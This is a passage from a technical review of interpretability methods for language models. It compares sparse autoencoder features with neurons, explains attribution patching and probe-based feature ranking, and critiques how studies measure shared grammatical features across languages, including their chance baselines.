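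In another experiment, which is harder to rebut, they created artificial vectors of 100 numbers, each combining an average of 20 out of 3,200 known directions. Some directions were common and others very rare. They then trained four types of SAE with the correct dictionary width and number of active features. All four explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true directions, and the TopK SAE recovered 43%. Almost all the recovered directions were among the most common ones.

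These vectors were probably more crowded than real ones. They had 20 active directions in 100 dimensions, which is about three times as dense as 160 in 2,304, if 160 is roughly the right number for Gemma. Even so, the bias towards common directions makes an SAE trained mostly on English more likely to miss a separate Turkish direction for the plural, and so to overstate how much English and Turkish share.

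### How many units carry agreement

A list of the top 30 units is informative only if those units do much of the work. Marks and colleagues measured how many units a model needs for subject-verb agreement, such as choosing "are" over "is" after "The parents". They looked for circuits, which are subsets of a model's units, with the connections between them, that can perform a task without the rest. To score a circuit C, they set every unit outside it to its average value and computed

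faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Here m is the model's preference for the correct verb form, M is the whole model, and ∅ is the model with every unit set to its average. If the preference is 4 for the whole model, 0 with every unit at its average, and 3 for the circuit, faithfulness is 0.75.

In Pythia-70M, fewer than 100 features accounted for most of the model's performance, but it took about 1,500 neurons to account for half of it. Removing a few features destroyed that performance, while achieving the same effect with neurons required removing hundreds.

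These numbers somewhat overstate how well the features do, because the feature circuits could also include SAE errors as units, and each error is a whole vector, not a single number. Marks and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the comparison unfair. When they left out the errors in the residual stream, the feature circuits performed much worse.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that earlier comparisons had also put neurons at a disadvantage. An MLP first computes a wide hidden vector, with more than 14,000 numbers per token in Llama 3.1 8B, and applies its nonlinear function there. It then compresses the result to the 4,096 numbers that it adds to the residual stream. Earlier comparisons had used this compressed output, whose axes are as arbitrary as those of the residual stream. Arora and colleagues used the wide hidden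 vector instead.

On the same agreement sentences, this change made the neuron circuits about 100 times smaller. Features from Llama Scope still had a small advantage, which disappeared when Arora and colleagues used a better estimate of each neuron's influence. About 200 neurons were then enough for almost perfect faithfulness, and removing them eliminated almost all of the model's agreement ability.

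They also traced how the model answers questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" From 257 influential neurons for this question, they picked 23 with meaningful automatic descriptions and sorted them into groups such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capital of a different state. Across 50 such questions, changing a single neuron switched most answers from the capital to the state. Some of the neurons for "capital" and "state" were described as specific to English and others as multilingual. Researchers may therefore be able to use MLP neurons to study the same cross-lingual questions they now study with features.

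This weakens the claim that a concept requires far more neurons than features, but it does not show that each neuron has only one meaning. A circuit for agreement is tested on short English sentences about parents and managers, so the test would not show whether a neuron also responds to Korean text or HTTP requests. A model can use few neurons for a task even if each of them has many other uses. Arora and colleagues also concede that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

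They still prefer neurons in some respects, because neurons leave no reconstruction error, need no extra training and avoid the splitting and absorption that affect SAE features. They recommend getting as far as possible with neurons before turning to dictionaries. This advice is of little help for work on the residual stream, which has no wide hidden vector with special axes.

### What shared neurons revealed about languages

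Before SAEs were available, researchers compared languages by their neurons, and two studies from 2022 show why they wanted a better unit. Stańczak and colleagues used a probe to learn which neurons, meaning coordinates of the last layer, were most useful for predicting, say, singular or plural. They found that two languages share about 20% of their top 50 neurons for a grammatical category. Overlap was higher between closely related languages and for languages with more training data. It was usually lower for categories with many values, such as case.

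Overlap was also higher in the base version of XLM-R than in the large one. Stańczak and colleagues suggest that a small model has to reuse abstractions across languages because it lacks the space to store them separately. Superposition could also explain the difference. A model with fewer neurons must put more concepts on each one, so two languages may use the same neuron more often even if their concepts are separate.

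Mueller, Xia and Linzen (2022), in *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Neurons in Multilingual Language Models*, measured how neurons affect the model's output, because a probe cannot show that the model uses a neuron. They set each neuron to the value it would have if the subject changed between singular and plural, and recorded how the model's choice of verb form shifted. They did this in English, French, German, Dutch and Finnish, for sentences with the verb directly after the subject and for sentences with words in between. Then they compared the 30 most influential neurons in each language.

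In XGLM, a model that predicts the next word, the overlap in agreement neurons between languages was significantly above chance for every sentence type. In multilingual BERT, which fills in masked words, it was mostly not significant. Even in XGLM, two languages shared far fewer neurons than two sentence types within one language, and Mueller, Xia and Linzen judged most agreement neurons to be language-specific. Model size may partly explain the difference between the models. Two random lists of 30 neurons have a 9% chance of sharing at least one in multilingual BERT, which has 9,984 neurons by their count, but only a 3% to 4% chance in XGLM, which has 25,600, so a single shared neuron is stronger evidence against chance in XGLM.

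Neither study settles whether languages share the concept itself, because the overlap in neurons can be low even when the direction is largely shared. For example, the plural directions of two languages might have a cosine of 0.5 across 768 neurons, where random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.04. If the coordinates of each direction are distributed like random draws from a bell curve, the 50 largest in one language will include only about 20% of the 50 largest in the other. Even with a cosine of 0.8, the overlap would be only about 45%. Stańczak and colleagues found an average overlap of 20%, but their probe did not select neurons by the size of the coordinates, so the match only suggests how much of the direction the languages could share.

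Comparing only the top 30 neurons makes this worse, because two languages could have entirely different top 30s and still share most of the other thousand or so neurons involved. Thirty neurons are about 0.1% of XGLM. Mueller, Xia and Linzen had to change 4.5% of the neurons, or about 1,150, to reproduce the full effect of changing the subject's number in the simplest English sentences. For French, they had to change 3.5%, or about 900.

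Overlap can also suggest that languages share a feature when they don't. A neuron that affects agreement in both English and French may contribute to a single plural direction or to two separate ones. Mueller, Xia and Linzen found that the top agreement neurons in English were almost never the top neurons for common word pairs or for plausible combinations such as "red apple", so it is unlikely that they merely tracked familiar phrases. This finding does not show whether there is one plural direction or two. They also note that some of the overlap might come from the model storing the same information several times.

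Features solve part of this problem. If English and French use the same plural direction and the SAE has found it, one feature should fire in both languages, however many neurons the direction covers. Some evidence from English suggests that sentences requiring similar processing share features. Marks and colleagues found that the circuits for "The secretaries near the cars have" and "The athlete that the managers like does" share over 85% of their features. The sentences differ in structure, but both require the model to carry the subject's number past another noun.

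The condition that the SAE has found the direction is hard to meet because SAEs miss many rare directions, and another dictionary for the same layer may divide the same information differently. The case for features is therefore strongest against neurons in the residual stream. Both 2022 studies used neurons of this general kind. The 9,984 neurons studied in multilingual BERT are 13 sets of 768, the width of its residual stream, so they do not include those in the wide hidden vectors inside the MLPs.

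Features are still easier to interpret than neurons in those hidden vectors, but they may no longer need shorter lists than neurons do. All the direct comparisons of features and neurons described here used English prompts. A multilingual comparison would rank both kinds of unit for "plural" in the same languages. It would then test which kind's overlap across languages better predicts whether an intervention that works in one language also works in another.

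## Ranking features by causal influence

A dictionary of 32,768 features is too large to compare by hand between English and Turkish, so researchers need a short list for each language. Brinkmann and colleagues rank the features by causal influence, meaning how much an output changes when one feature changes and everything else at its layer stays the same. The list depends on the choice of output, which could be the model's next word or the score of a probe. Measuring the change exactly for every feature is slow, so researchers estimate it, and the estimation method can also affect the list.

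### The indirect effect

The measurement usually starts from a minimal pair, two sentences that differ in one concept value. Brinkmann and colleagues give this example:

- The parents near the cars → were
- The parent near the cars → was

The word "cars" is plural in both sentences, so a model that matched the verb to the nearest noun would get the second one wrong. A metric m expresses the model's choice as a single number, such as m = log P("were") − log P("was"), which is positive when the model assigns the plural verb a higher probability.

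The indirect effect of a component a is the change in m when the model reads the first sentence but a takes the value it has on the second. Marks and colleagues write it as

IE(a) = m(x_clean | do(a = a_patch)) − m(x_clean)

where x_clean is the first sentence, a_patch is the component's value on the second, and "do" means that researchers set this value by hand. The effect is "indirect" because the change from "parents" to "parent" reaches the output only through this one component.

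Measuring a feature's indirect effect by activation patching takes three runs of the model. The first two give the feature's activation on the clean sentence, f_i, and on the other sentence, f_i′. In the third, researchers run the clean sentence again but add (f_i′ − f_i)v_i to the activation vector at the SAE's layer before the later layers run, keeping the other features and the reconstruction error fixed. If m falls from 3 in the first run to 1 in the third, the indirect effect is −2.

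Testing each additional feature takes another run. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, calculate that a prompt of 1,024 tokens in Chinchilla 70B, a DeepMind model, has 2.7 billion neuron activations to test. Fewer features need testing, because a feature that is inactive on both sentences has no effect. If about 100 of the 32,768 features are active on each token, a sentence of 20 tokens takes between 2,000 and 4,000 runs instead of 655,360. That is feasible for one sentence, but not for hundreds of sentences in each of 23 languages.

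### Estimating the effect from a gradient

Attribution patching replaces all these runs with a slope. The gradient ∂m/∂f_i is the rate at which m changes as the feature's activation changes, starting from its value on the clean sentence. Multiplying it by the actual change in activation gives the estimate:

IE(f_i) ≈ (f_i′ − f_i) · ∂m/∂f_i

If a feature's activation falls from 4 to 1 and the gradient is 0.5, the estimated effect on m is −1.5. One backward pass gives ∇ₓm, the gradient of m with respect to the whole activation vector. The gradient for each feature is then a dot product, ∂m/∂f_i = ∇ₓm · v_i, so two forward passes and one backward pass are enough to score every feature in the dictionary.

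Attribution patching fails when the output levels off. Suppose that m = min(1, a), and that a falls from 2 to 0. Then m falls by 1, from 1 to 0. But the curve is flat at a = 2, so the gradient is 0, the estimated change is 0 × (0 − 2) = 0, and the component appears to have no influence. If a rises from 0 to 2 instead, the gradient at 0 is 1, so the estimated change is 2, although m rises by only 1.

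*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* introduced a remedy in 2017, called integrated gradients, which averages the gradient along the straight path between the two values. Marks and colleagues, and later Brinkmann and colleagues, approximate it with K = 10 steps:

IE(a) ≈ (a_patch − a_clean) · (1/K) · (sum of ∂m/∂a at K points on the path)

In the example, the points are a = 0, 0.2, 0.4, ..., 1.8. The gradient is 1 at the five points below a = 1 and 0 at the four points above it. At a = 1 the curve has a corner and no single gradient, so we can count it as 0. The average is then 0.5, and 0.5 × (0 − 2) = −1, which is the true change. Counting the gradient at the corner as 1 would have given −1.2, so ten steps give only an approximation. Both papers print the formula without the factor 1/K, while *SAGE* (Venhoff, Calinescu and colleagues, 2024) includes it. Leaving it out makes every score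 ten times larger but does not change the ranking.

To save time, researchers can move all the features of a layer along the path together. The scores then add up to the effect of changing all the features at once, but a feature's score may differ from its own indirect effect. Suppose m = min(1, a₁ + a₂), with both activations at 1. Setting either one to zero leaves m at 1, so each has an indirect effect of 0. Setting both to zero lowers m by 1, and integrated gradients assign −0.5 to each. If a model stores "plural" twice, the integrated-gradients scores are arguably more useful, since exact patching of single features would leave both copies off the list.

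### How far to trust the estimates

For SAE features, Marks and colleagues found that plain attribution patching was accurate in most of Pythia-70M. It underestimated effects in the first MLP and the early layers of the residual stream, so they used integrated gradients. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023), however, found only a weak correlation (R² = 0.27) between estimated and exact effects for the connections between a model's components. The estimates tended to be about twice as large as the exact effects. For the connection with the largest estimate, the output levelled off along the path, as in the example where a rises from 0 to 2.

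Kramár and colleagues describe a second kind of failure, in which two effects nearly cancel. Suppose a component raises m by 10 directly and lowers it by 9 through a later layer, so its total effect is 1. If the gradient-based estimate of the second effect is 10% too large, the estimated total is 10 − 9.9 = 0.1, a tenth of the true value.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, trace most of the error in attribution patching to the layers after the component, which respond nonlinearly to the change. They approximate the missing part as ½δᵀHδ, where δ is the change in activation and H is the matrix of second derivatives of m. Estimating it takes one more backward pass. A five-step version reduced the error by up to 82% on Llama-3.1-8B. They did not measure how much error the SAE's encoder might add.

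There may also be only a few large errors. In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026), four components accounted for 80% of the total error on GPT-2, which is a reason to check some components exactly. Kramár and colleagues recommend ranking everything by the estimate and then running activation patching on the top candidates. This check removes features that do not belong on the list, but it cannot restore one whose estimate was wrongly 0. To look for those features, they patch random groups of the remaining components.

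The choice of estimator matters a great deal when comparing ranked lists. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), Li and Subramani ranked the attention heads and MLPs of five models for six tasks, using both a version of integrated gradients and relevance patching, which replaces the gradient with a different backward signal. The two estimators' scores for the same example had a rank correlation of only 0.36. The sets of components they selected for the same task had a Jaccard index of 0.23, compared with 0.56 for the sets that integrated gradients selected for two different tasks.

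Changing the estimator therefore changed the selection more than changing the task did. These components are much coarser than SAE features, so the numbers do not apply to features. But the result suggests that two languages could share part of their lists because the estimator ranks the same components highly everywhere. Comparing unrelated concepts with the same estimator would show how much overlap to expect from this bias alone.

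### Sentences without a partner

Minimal pairs are easy to write in English but harder to collect in bulk. Treebanks, which are collections of grammatically annotated text, label number and tense but don't pair each singular sentence with a plural version. Pairs can also fail to line up token by token. If a tokenizer splits "köpekler" into "köpek" and "ler", the singular "köpek" has no token to compare with "ler".

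For a single sentence x, Marks and colleagues use zero as the comparison value:

IE(a) = m(x | do(a = 0)) − m(x)

Ablating a feature means setting its activation f_i to zero. The attribution estimate of the resulting change in a metric m is −f_i · ∂m/∂f_i, and integrated gradients replace this gradient with its average between the feature's activation and zero. Zero is a natural choice because a feature is inactive on most tokens, whereas a neuron in the residual stream has no such default value.

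Patching in activations from a minimal pair can rank features differently from setting activations to zero. In "The parents near the cars", a plural feature probably fires on both "parents" and "cars". If its activation on "cars" is the same when the subject is "parent", patching that activation changes nothing, so its indirect effect there is 0. Setting it to zero may well change the output. A minimal pair therefore isolates the plural that controls the verb, while setting activations to zero can include the effect of any plural in the sentence.

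Researchers also have to combine scores from many sentences. When all the sentences follow one template, Marks and colleagues treat the same feature at two positions as two separate components. Otherwise they sum each feature's effects over all tokens, then average over sentences. A feature that raises m in half the sentences and lowers it equally in the other half would average to 0. Kramár and colleagues avoid this by averaging the absolute values of the estimates, but then a feature with an inconsistent effect can rank as high as one that always supports the plural.

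### When the output is a probe's score

For their cross-lingual comparison, Brinkmann and colleagues use the score of a linear probe as the metric instead of the model's choice of verb. The probe for each concept and language takes as input the sum of the activation vectors over all T tokens in a sentence, at the same layer as the SAE. These choices make the problem much simpler because no nonlinear layer lies between the features and the score.

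The simplification follows from two equations of the published setup. The probe's score is

s = w · (x₁ + x₂ + … + x_T) + c

where w contains the probe's weights and c is a constant. The SAE writes each activation vector as x_t = b + f₁(x_t)v₁ + … + f_M(x_t)v_M + ε(x_t). Let F_i be the sum of feature i's activations over all tokens in the sentence. Substituting the second equation into the first gives

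s = F₁(w·v₁) + F₂(w·v₂) + … + F_M(w·v_M) + (terms without any feature activation)

The score is linear in the features. Setting feature i to zero on every token removes one term and leaves the others alone, so its indirect effect is exactly

IE_i = −F_i (w·v_i)

The gradient is w·v_i everywhere on the path to zero, so attribution patching, integrated gradients and activation patching agree. The second derivatives that cause errors in Zhang and Wang's analysis are zero here. Ten steps of integrated gradients take more computing time but give the same ranking as one step.

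*Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024) uses nearly the same formula. It subtracts the feature's mean activation on texts without the concept from its mean activation on texts with it, then multiplies the difference by the dot product of the probe's weights and the feature's decoder direction. A gradient-based estimate is needed only when the probe and the SAE are at different layers.

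The product has two factors, and ranking by either one alone can give a different winner. Suppose that three features are active in a plural sentence:

| Feature | Summed activation F | Alignment w·v | Effect of setting it to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0.4 | −1.2 |
| 2 | 10 | 0.05 | −0.5 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.9 | −0.45 |

Ranking by activation puts feature 2 first. It might respond strongly to all French text, which would make it almost useless for telling plural from singular. Ranking by alignment puts feature 3 first, although it barely fires. Ranking by effect puts feature 1 first, because removing it lowers the probe's log-odds of "plural" by 1.2.

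The sign of a feature's alignment also matters. A singular feature would have a negative alignment, so setting it to zero would raise the plural score. Ranking by absolute size would list singular and plural features together, which suits a study of grammatical number as a whole. To compare languages on the plural alone, researchers would have to keep only the features with positive alignment.

Summing over tokens favours features that fire on every token. A feature with an activation of 0.5 on each of 30 tokens and an alignment of 0.1 has an effect of −1.5, larger than that of feature 1 in the table. This could distort comparisons between languages, because tokenizers split some languages into more pieces than others. A feature that fires weakly on every piece would rank higher in the language that is split into more pieces, even if the model treats the plural the same way in both. Averaging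 over tokens would not help, since it divides every feature's effect in the sentence by the same number.

### Influence on the probe and influence on the text

The formula uses the probe's weights, the decoder direction and the feature's activations, all from one layer, and has no term for later layers. A feature can therefore rank first even if no later layer uses its direction, because the ranking measures influence on the probe, not on the model's output. Probes have long had this weakness. Ablating a feature is a causal intervention, but here its effect is measured on a classifier that researchers trained themselves.

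Brinkmann and colleagues mention that some features that strongly affected the probe did not have a similar effect on the text the model generated. They describe this as anecdotal and give no count. They suggest that a model may represent a concept while reading without using the same features to express it. They also show that changing certain features can alter the grammar of a translation, but they picked the features for that experiment by hand, one per concept.

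Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, measured the difference between these two roles directly. They call a feature an input feature if it mainly responds to particular words in the text, and an output feature if it mainly makes the model produce particular words. To find the words that a feature might promote, they passed its decoder direction through the model's final step, which converts vectors into scores for every token in the vocabulary, and took the 20 highest-scoring tokens. They then computed two scores:

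- **Input score:** the share of the feature's top-activating tokens that are among these 20.
- **Output score:** how much the best-placed of the 20 gains in rank-weighted probability when researchers strongly amplify the feature on the neutral prompt "In my experience,".

One feature in layer 8 of Gemma 2 2B fired on "primary" and had an input score of 0.82 but an output score near 0. Amplifying it moderately had no visible effect, and amplifying it strongly made the model repeat the word "school". A feature in layer 22 had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Amplifying it made the model write a coherent sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess.

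Arad and colleagues scored 100 random features in each layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. In the first half of the layers, features tended to have high input scores and output scores near 0. In the last third, the pattern was reversed, and in the layers between, both scores were low. Few features scored high on both. Brinkmann and colleagues rank features from layer 16 of Llama-3-8B, which is halfway through the model. If Llama resembles Gemma, this is about where features with high input scores give way to features with low scores on both measures.

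The output score is a poor test for grammar, though, because it is based on a fixed set of words. A plural feature might promote "were" in one sentence, "have" in another, and no particular word after "In my experience,". A low output score in the middle layers could also mean that the feature affects the text through later features. These results therefore suggest a gap between what a feature detects and how it affects the output, but they don't show how large that gap is for number or tense.

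The practical benefit of choosing features by their effect on the output is also smaller than it first appears. Arad and colleagues steered an instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B with features from the benchmark AxBench, which scores whether the output contains the intended concept, reads fluently and follows the instruction:

| Features used for steering | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| All, as the benchmark reported | 0.191 | 0.140 |
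| All, in the rerun by Arad and colleagues | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Only those with an output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

The paper describes the improvement as two- to threefold, based on comparing the last row with the first. Compared with the paper's own rerun, the filter improved the score by 86% at layer 20 and 21% at layer 31. The filter also drops concepts whose features fail it, so the last row averages over fewer and perhaps easier concepts.

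There is some evidence that a feature's closeness to a probe predicts its effect on the text. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found that picking the features with the highest activation statistics was not the best way to steer a model. Features similar to the probe's direction tended to steer about equally well, even when the statistics had not selected them. The factor w·v_i may therefore contain some information about generation, but how much will vary with the concept and the layer.

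To find features that influence the text, researchers can use the verb preference m as the metric. The exact formula then no longer applies, because the later layers are not linear. This metric also requires two competing words in each language, such as "was" and "were" in English, but Chinese verbs do not change with the number of the subject. A probe requires only labeled sentences, so it is easier to apply to many languages and concepts at once.

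### Ranking by how often a feature fires

The simplest alternative ranks features by how often they fire, or by their average activation, on text that contains the concept. This requires no gradient, but it does not show whether a feature affects any output. *Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations* (2026) compared how often features fire with whether attribution patching marked them as causally relevant, in 20 SAEs of four types. In gated, ReLU and one related type of SAE, features that fired rarely were more likely to be marked as relevant, with rank correlations between −0.70 and −0.10. But in TopK SAEs, features that fired often were more likely to be marked as relevant, with a correlation of +0.74.

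The difference probably comes from the selection rule. In a TopK SAE, a feature fires only if its activation is among the k largest, so features that fire often also tend to have high activations. These tend to raise the attribution score, which multiplies the gradient by the activation. Ranking by frequency would therefore be a tolerable substitute for causal ranking in a TopK dictionary, but misleading in the gated SAEs that Brinkmann and colleagues trained. This is likely to affect comparisons of feature lists from different dictionaries.

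Comparing how often features fire on two kinds of text removes those that fire everywhere, but it can still select the wrong ones. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) ranked features in Gemma 3 4B by how much more often they fired on texts with step-by-step reasoning than on other texts. Of the top 100, 96 responded to particular tokens, and the other four were not reasoning features either.

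The same could happen with the plural. In French, the article "les" occurs only with plural nouns, so a feature that fires only on "les" would rank near the top for French and never appear on the Turkish list. Ranking features by their effect on a probe does not prevent this, because a probe for the French plural can rely on "les". It does exclude frequent features that are irrelevant to the probe. Otherwise, features for French text would lower the overlap between the two lists, and features that fire on commas or full stops in any language would raise it.

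### Features that enter or leave a TopK selection

TopK SAEs also make it harder to determine how one feature influences others, because a small change can alter which features are active. Suppose that k = 2 and the encoder gives three features the scores 3, 1.1 and 1, so only the first two are active. If an intervention at an earlier layer lowers the second score to 0.9, the third feature replaces the second. The second activation falls from 1.1 to 0, and the third rises from 0 to 1. A gradient computed before the intervention predicts a drop of 0.2 in the second feature and no change in the third.

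Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, tested five public pairs of TopK SAEs, each pair covering two neighbouring layers of a small Pythia model. Setting a single feature to zero changed which features were active at the next layer in 74% to 89% of cases. When the active set changed, the features that entered or left it accounted for 73% to 84% of the total change in activations, measured as squared length, and first-order estimates miss their contribution.

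For the pair of SAEs Li studied most closely, the usual first-order prediction had a median error of 74% of the size of the true change. Adding the predicted changes to all the encoder scores and then reapplying the TopK rule reduced the error to 12%. In a pair of ReLU SAEs, where activations grow continuously from zero, features that switched on or off accounted for only 5% of the change, and the usual prediction was off by 7.5%.

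The corrected method predicted the features more accurately than the usual method but predicted the model's behaviour less accurately. Li put each method's predicted activations back into the model and compared the resulting shift in its choice between a singular and a plural verb with the real shift. The average error was 0.146 for the usual method and 0.285 for the corrected one, while assuming no shift gave 0.237. When one feature replaces another, the reconstruction jumps much further than the model's own activation vector does. In the real model, the reconstruction error changes at the same time and cancels the excess, but Li's test kept that error fixed.

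The TopK cutoff does not cause errors when features are ranked by their effect on the score of a probe at the SAE's own layer. That calculation involves no second SAE and holds the other features fixed, so it is exact even for a TopK dictionary. Ranking features by their effect on the model's choice of verb also avoids this error if researchers insert only one SAE, because the model's later layers have no TopK rule. The error arises when researchers use dictionaries such as Llama Scope or Qwen-Scope to trace how a plural feature in one layer activates features in the next, and then compare those connections between languages. A connection could seem to exist in French but not in Turkish only because the receiving feature was just above the cutoff in French and just below it in Turkish.

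## Measuring overlap across languages with the most influential features

After ranking the features for "plural" in each language, researchers must decide how many to keep from each ranking and how to count the ones in common. Brinkmann and colleagues kept 32 per language and used the Jaccard index. They found that up to half of the features were shared, but interpreting that figure requires knowing how much overlap the method would produce without any shared grammar.

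### From treebank to overlap

The labels came from Universal Dependencies 2.1, a collection of treebanks in many languages. Brinkmann and colleagues used the 23 languages that Aya-23 supports, including English, French, Arabic, Korean, Turkish and Vietnamese. They kept only concepts with labels in at least six of these languages. That left 14 concept values: four cases (nominative, accusative, dative and genitive), masculine and feminine, singular and plural, first, second and third person, present and past tense, and negation.

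The procedure has four steps:

1. Train a linear probe for one concept in one language, using layer-16 activation vectors summed over each sentence.
2. Score all 32,768 features by their effect on the probe.
3. Keep the 32 features with the largest effects.
4. Repeat this for the other languages and compute the Jaccard index of the lists.

A list of 32 features covers only 0.1% of the dictionary. Brinkmann and colleagues kept it short because a few features accounted for most of the effect on the probes, while many others each had a weak effect.

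They do not explain how they combine more than two lists into one number, but they probably average over pairs of languages. They could instead have divided the number of features on every list by the number on at least one list. That ratio cannot rise as languages are added, though, which would fit poorly with their finding that overlap was greater for concepts that more languages have.

### Which features the languages shared

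Overlap reached about 50% for some concept values and was lower for others. Grammatical number, which many of the languages mark, was among the concepts with more overlap. Feature 22860 was among the most influential for all 15 languages that inflect for gender. Brinkmann and colleagues also inspected some features by hand, including feature 31536, which they describe as a plural-noun feature. Their examples for it come from English, German, Finnish and Indonesian. Finnish was not among the 23 languages, and the Indonesian example forms its plural by repeating the noun ("lelaki-lelaki", men).

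Llama-3-8B and Aya-23-8B had similar overlaps, with a few exceptions such as negation. Over 90% of Llama's training text is English, so Brinkmann and colleagues suggest that a model can learn shared grammatical concepts without balanced training text. But they trained both SAEs on the same mostly English text, which may have inflated both overlaps and hidden a real difference between the models.

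They also counted how many languages' lists each feature appeared on. The counts roughly followed a power law, with many features appearing on one or two lists and a few on nearly all of them.

### Reading the number

With lists of 32, a Jaccard index of 0.5 corresponds to about 21 shared features, or two thirds of each list:

| Shared features | Share of each list | Jaccard index |
|---|---|---|
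| 8 | 25% | 0.14 |
| 16 | 50% | 0.33 |
| 21 | 66% | 0.49 |
| 24 | 75% | 0.60 |

The conversion matters when comparing studies. The 20% that Stańczak and colleagues found for neurons is a share of each list, so the matching figure here is 67%, not 50%. The comparison is still rough because the models and ranking methods differ. Also, the 20% is an average over many categories, while the 67% applies only to the concept values with the most overlap.

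The power law and the Jaccard index describe the same lists, but "roughly a power law" is compatible with quite different amounts of sharing. Suppose that 15 languages have lists of 32 features each, which makes 480 places, and that the number of features on exactly n lists is 32/n. Then 32 features appear on only one list, 16 on exactly two, and so on, down to about two on all 15. Two languages share 16 features on average, for a Jaccard index of about 0.33. If the counts fall off more steeply, in proportion to 1/n², the index is only about 0.14.

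In the first example, about 30% of the 106 different features are specific to one language, but they occupy only 32 of the 480 places, or about two on each list. The widely shared features take up most of the places because each is counted many times.

### Removing the shared features

To test how much the probes depend on shared features, Brinkmann and colleagues set groups of features to zero and measured the probes' performance again. They called a feature multilingual if it was on the lists of at least two languages. In Llama, removing all multilingual features lowered average performance to 61%.

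They then ranked these features by the number of languages in which each was influential and by the average strength of its effect. Removing only the top quarter lowered performance to 64% (67% in the first version of the paper, from January 2025). They conclude that a small set of features shared by many languages explains most of the probes' behaviour.

The obvious comparison is with removing features that appear on only one language's list. Brinkmann and colleagues include this ablation in a chart in the published version, but they give no figure for it in the text and do not say whether they removed the same number of features in both ablations. In the example with 32/n features on n lists, removing the multilingual features takes away about 30 of a language's 32 top features, and removing the monolingual ones takes away about two. With the steeper curve, the numbers are 22 and 10. In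 both cases, the multilingual ablation would do more damage even if every feature on the lists mattered equally.

In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025) ran a similar experiment with neurons and controlled for the number of neurons removed. In seven models, they removed the 1% of neurons that responded most to a grammatical phenomenon, such as agreement between subject and verb. The models' accuracy at preferring grammatical sentences fell by 7.6 percentage points on average, compared with 1.7 points when a random 1% was removed. For SAE features, a random set would be too weak a control, because most of its features would be inactive. A better test would remove equal numbers of multilingual and monolingual features from each language's list, matched for their effect on the probe.

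Requiring a feature to appear on only two languages' lists is also a weak test of whether it is multilingual. Suppose that the 32 features for each of 15 languages were drawn at random from the same 500 candidates. Any two languages would share only about two features, for a Jaccard index of 0.03. But about 19 of the 32 features on each list would also appear on at least one other list, and so count as multilingual. In real data, a feature could also qualify by being influential only in Spanish and Portuguese.

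Evidence from another kind of feature also favours a higher threshold for counting a feature as shared. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* looked for features tied to particular languages or groups of languages in Llama 3.2 1B. Features shared by two to eight of the 15 languages studied were spread over the layers much like language-specific ones, while those shared by nine or more were concentrated in the early and middle layers. These are not grammar features, but the result is a reason not to treat all features on two or more lists as one group. Ablating the top quarter partly addresses this problem.

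However, the small gap between 64% and 61% is weaker evidence than it looks. If the two classes are equally common, guessing gives 50%, so a probe already down to 64% can fall only 14 more points before reaching chance. Sorting partly by effect strength also makes the top quarter more damaging than an average quarter.

A probe can lose accuracy after ablation even if the remaining vector still contains the information. Suppose that plural sentences have an average score of +2 and singular ones −2, and that the removed features contribute 5 to the plural score and 3 to the singular score. Setting the features to zero changes the scores to −3 and −5. The probe now classifies every sentence as singular and is right half the time, although a new cutoff at −4 would still separate the two groups. Setting the features' contribution to its average of 4 instead would give +1 and −1, and the original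 cutoff of 0 would still work. Comparing zero with average values, or retraining the probe after the ablation, would show whether the ablation removed the concept or only shifted the scores.

The project page for *Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts Across Typologically Diverse Languages* (2025) describes the result as a drop to near chance in the model's own ability to predict grammatical properties such as agreement. However, the paper's ablation experiment measured the probes, and a probe can fail while the model still chooses the right verb.

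### How much overlap to expect by chance

Two random lists of 32 features from a dictionary of 32,768 would share 32²/32,768 ≈ 0.03 features on average, far fewer than 21. That baseline is too low, because most features never fire on a given set of sentences and so cannot appear on either list. If only 500 features are realistic candidates, the expected overlap rises to about two.

Features that fire on almost every token can raise it much further. Suppose there are 40 such features and each language's list contains a random 24 of them. Two lists would share about 24²/40 = 14 features and have a Jaccard index of 0.29, even if they shared no grammatical concept.

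Stańczak and colleagues tested their neuron overlaps against random lists, so their results have a milder form of the same weakness. They corrected for the number of comparisons, limiting the probability of even one false positive to 5%. For grammatical number, they compared 666 pairs of languages, and about 33 would have passed an uncorrected 5% threshold by chance. However, the correction does not account for any neurons that rank highly in every language for reasons unrelated to grammatical number.

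#### Shuffling the labels

A fairer baseline keeps each feature's activity and removes only its relation to the concept. Kialy, Shtarkberg and Klein (*A Universal Vibe?*, 2026) used such a baseline to study slang in Gemma 2 9B, with dictionaries of 131,072 features. They collected English, Hebrew and Russian sentences with words that have both a literal and a slang meaning, such as "fire" and "sick". For each language, they ranked features by how much more often each one fired on the slang uses than on the literal ones, and kept the top 100.

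Nine features were on all three lists at layer 9, and ten at layer 20. Most of the others were specific to one language:

| Features on | Layer 9 | Layer 20 |
|---|---|---|
| All three lists | 9 | 10 |
| Exactly two lists | 32 | 30 |
| One list only | 209 | 210 |

To find the chance level, Kialy and colleagues shuffled the labels "slang" and "literal" within each language, ranked the features again, and repeated this 10,000 times. The three lists shared 0.74 features on average, and never more than seven. The real overlap is clearly above chance. But three random lists of 100 features would share only about 0.00006 on average, so accounting for feature activity raised the baseline more than ten-thousandfold.

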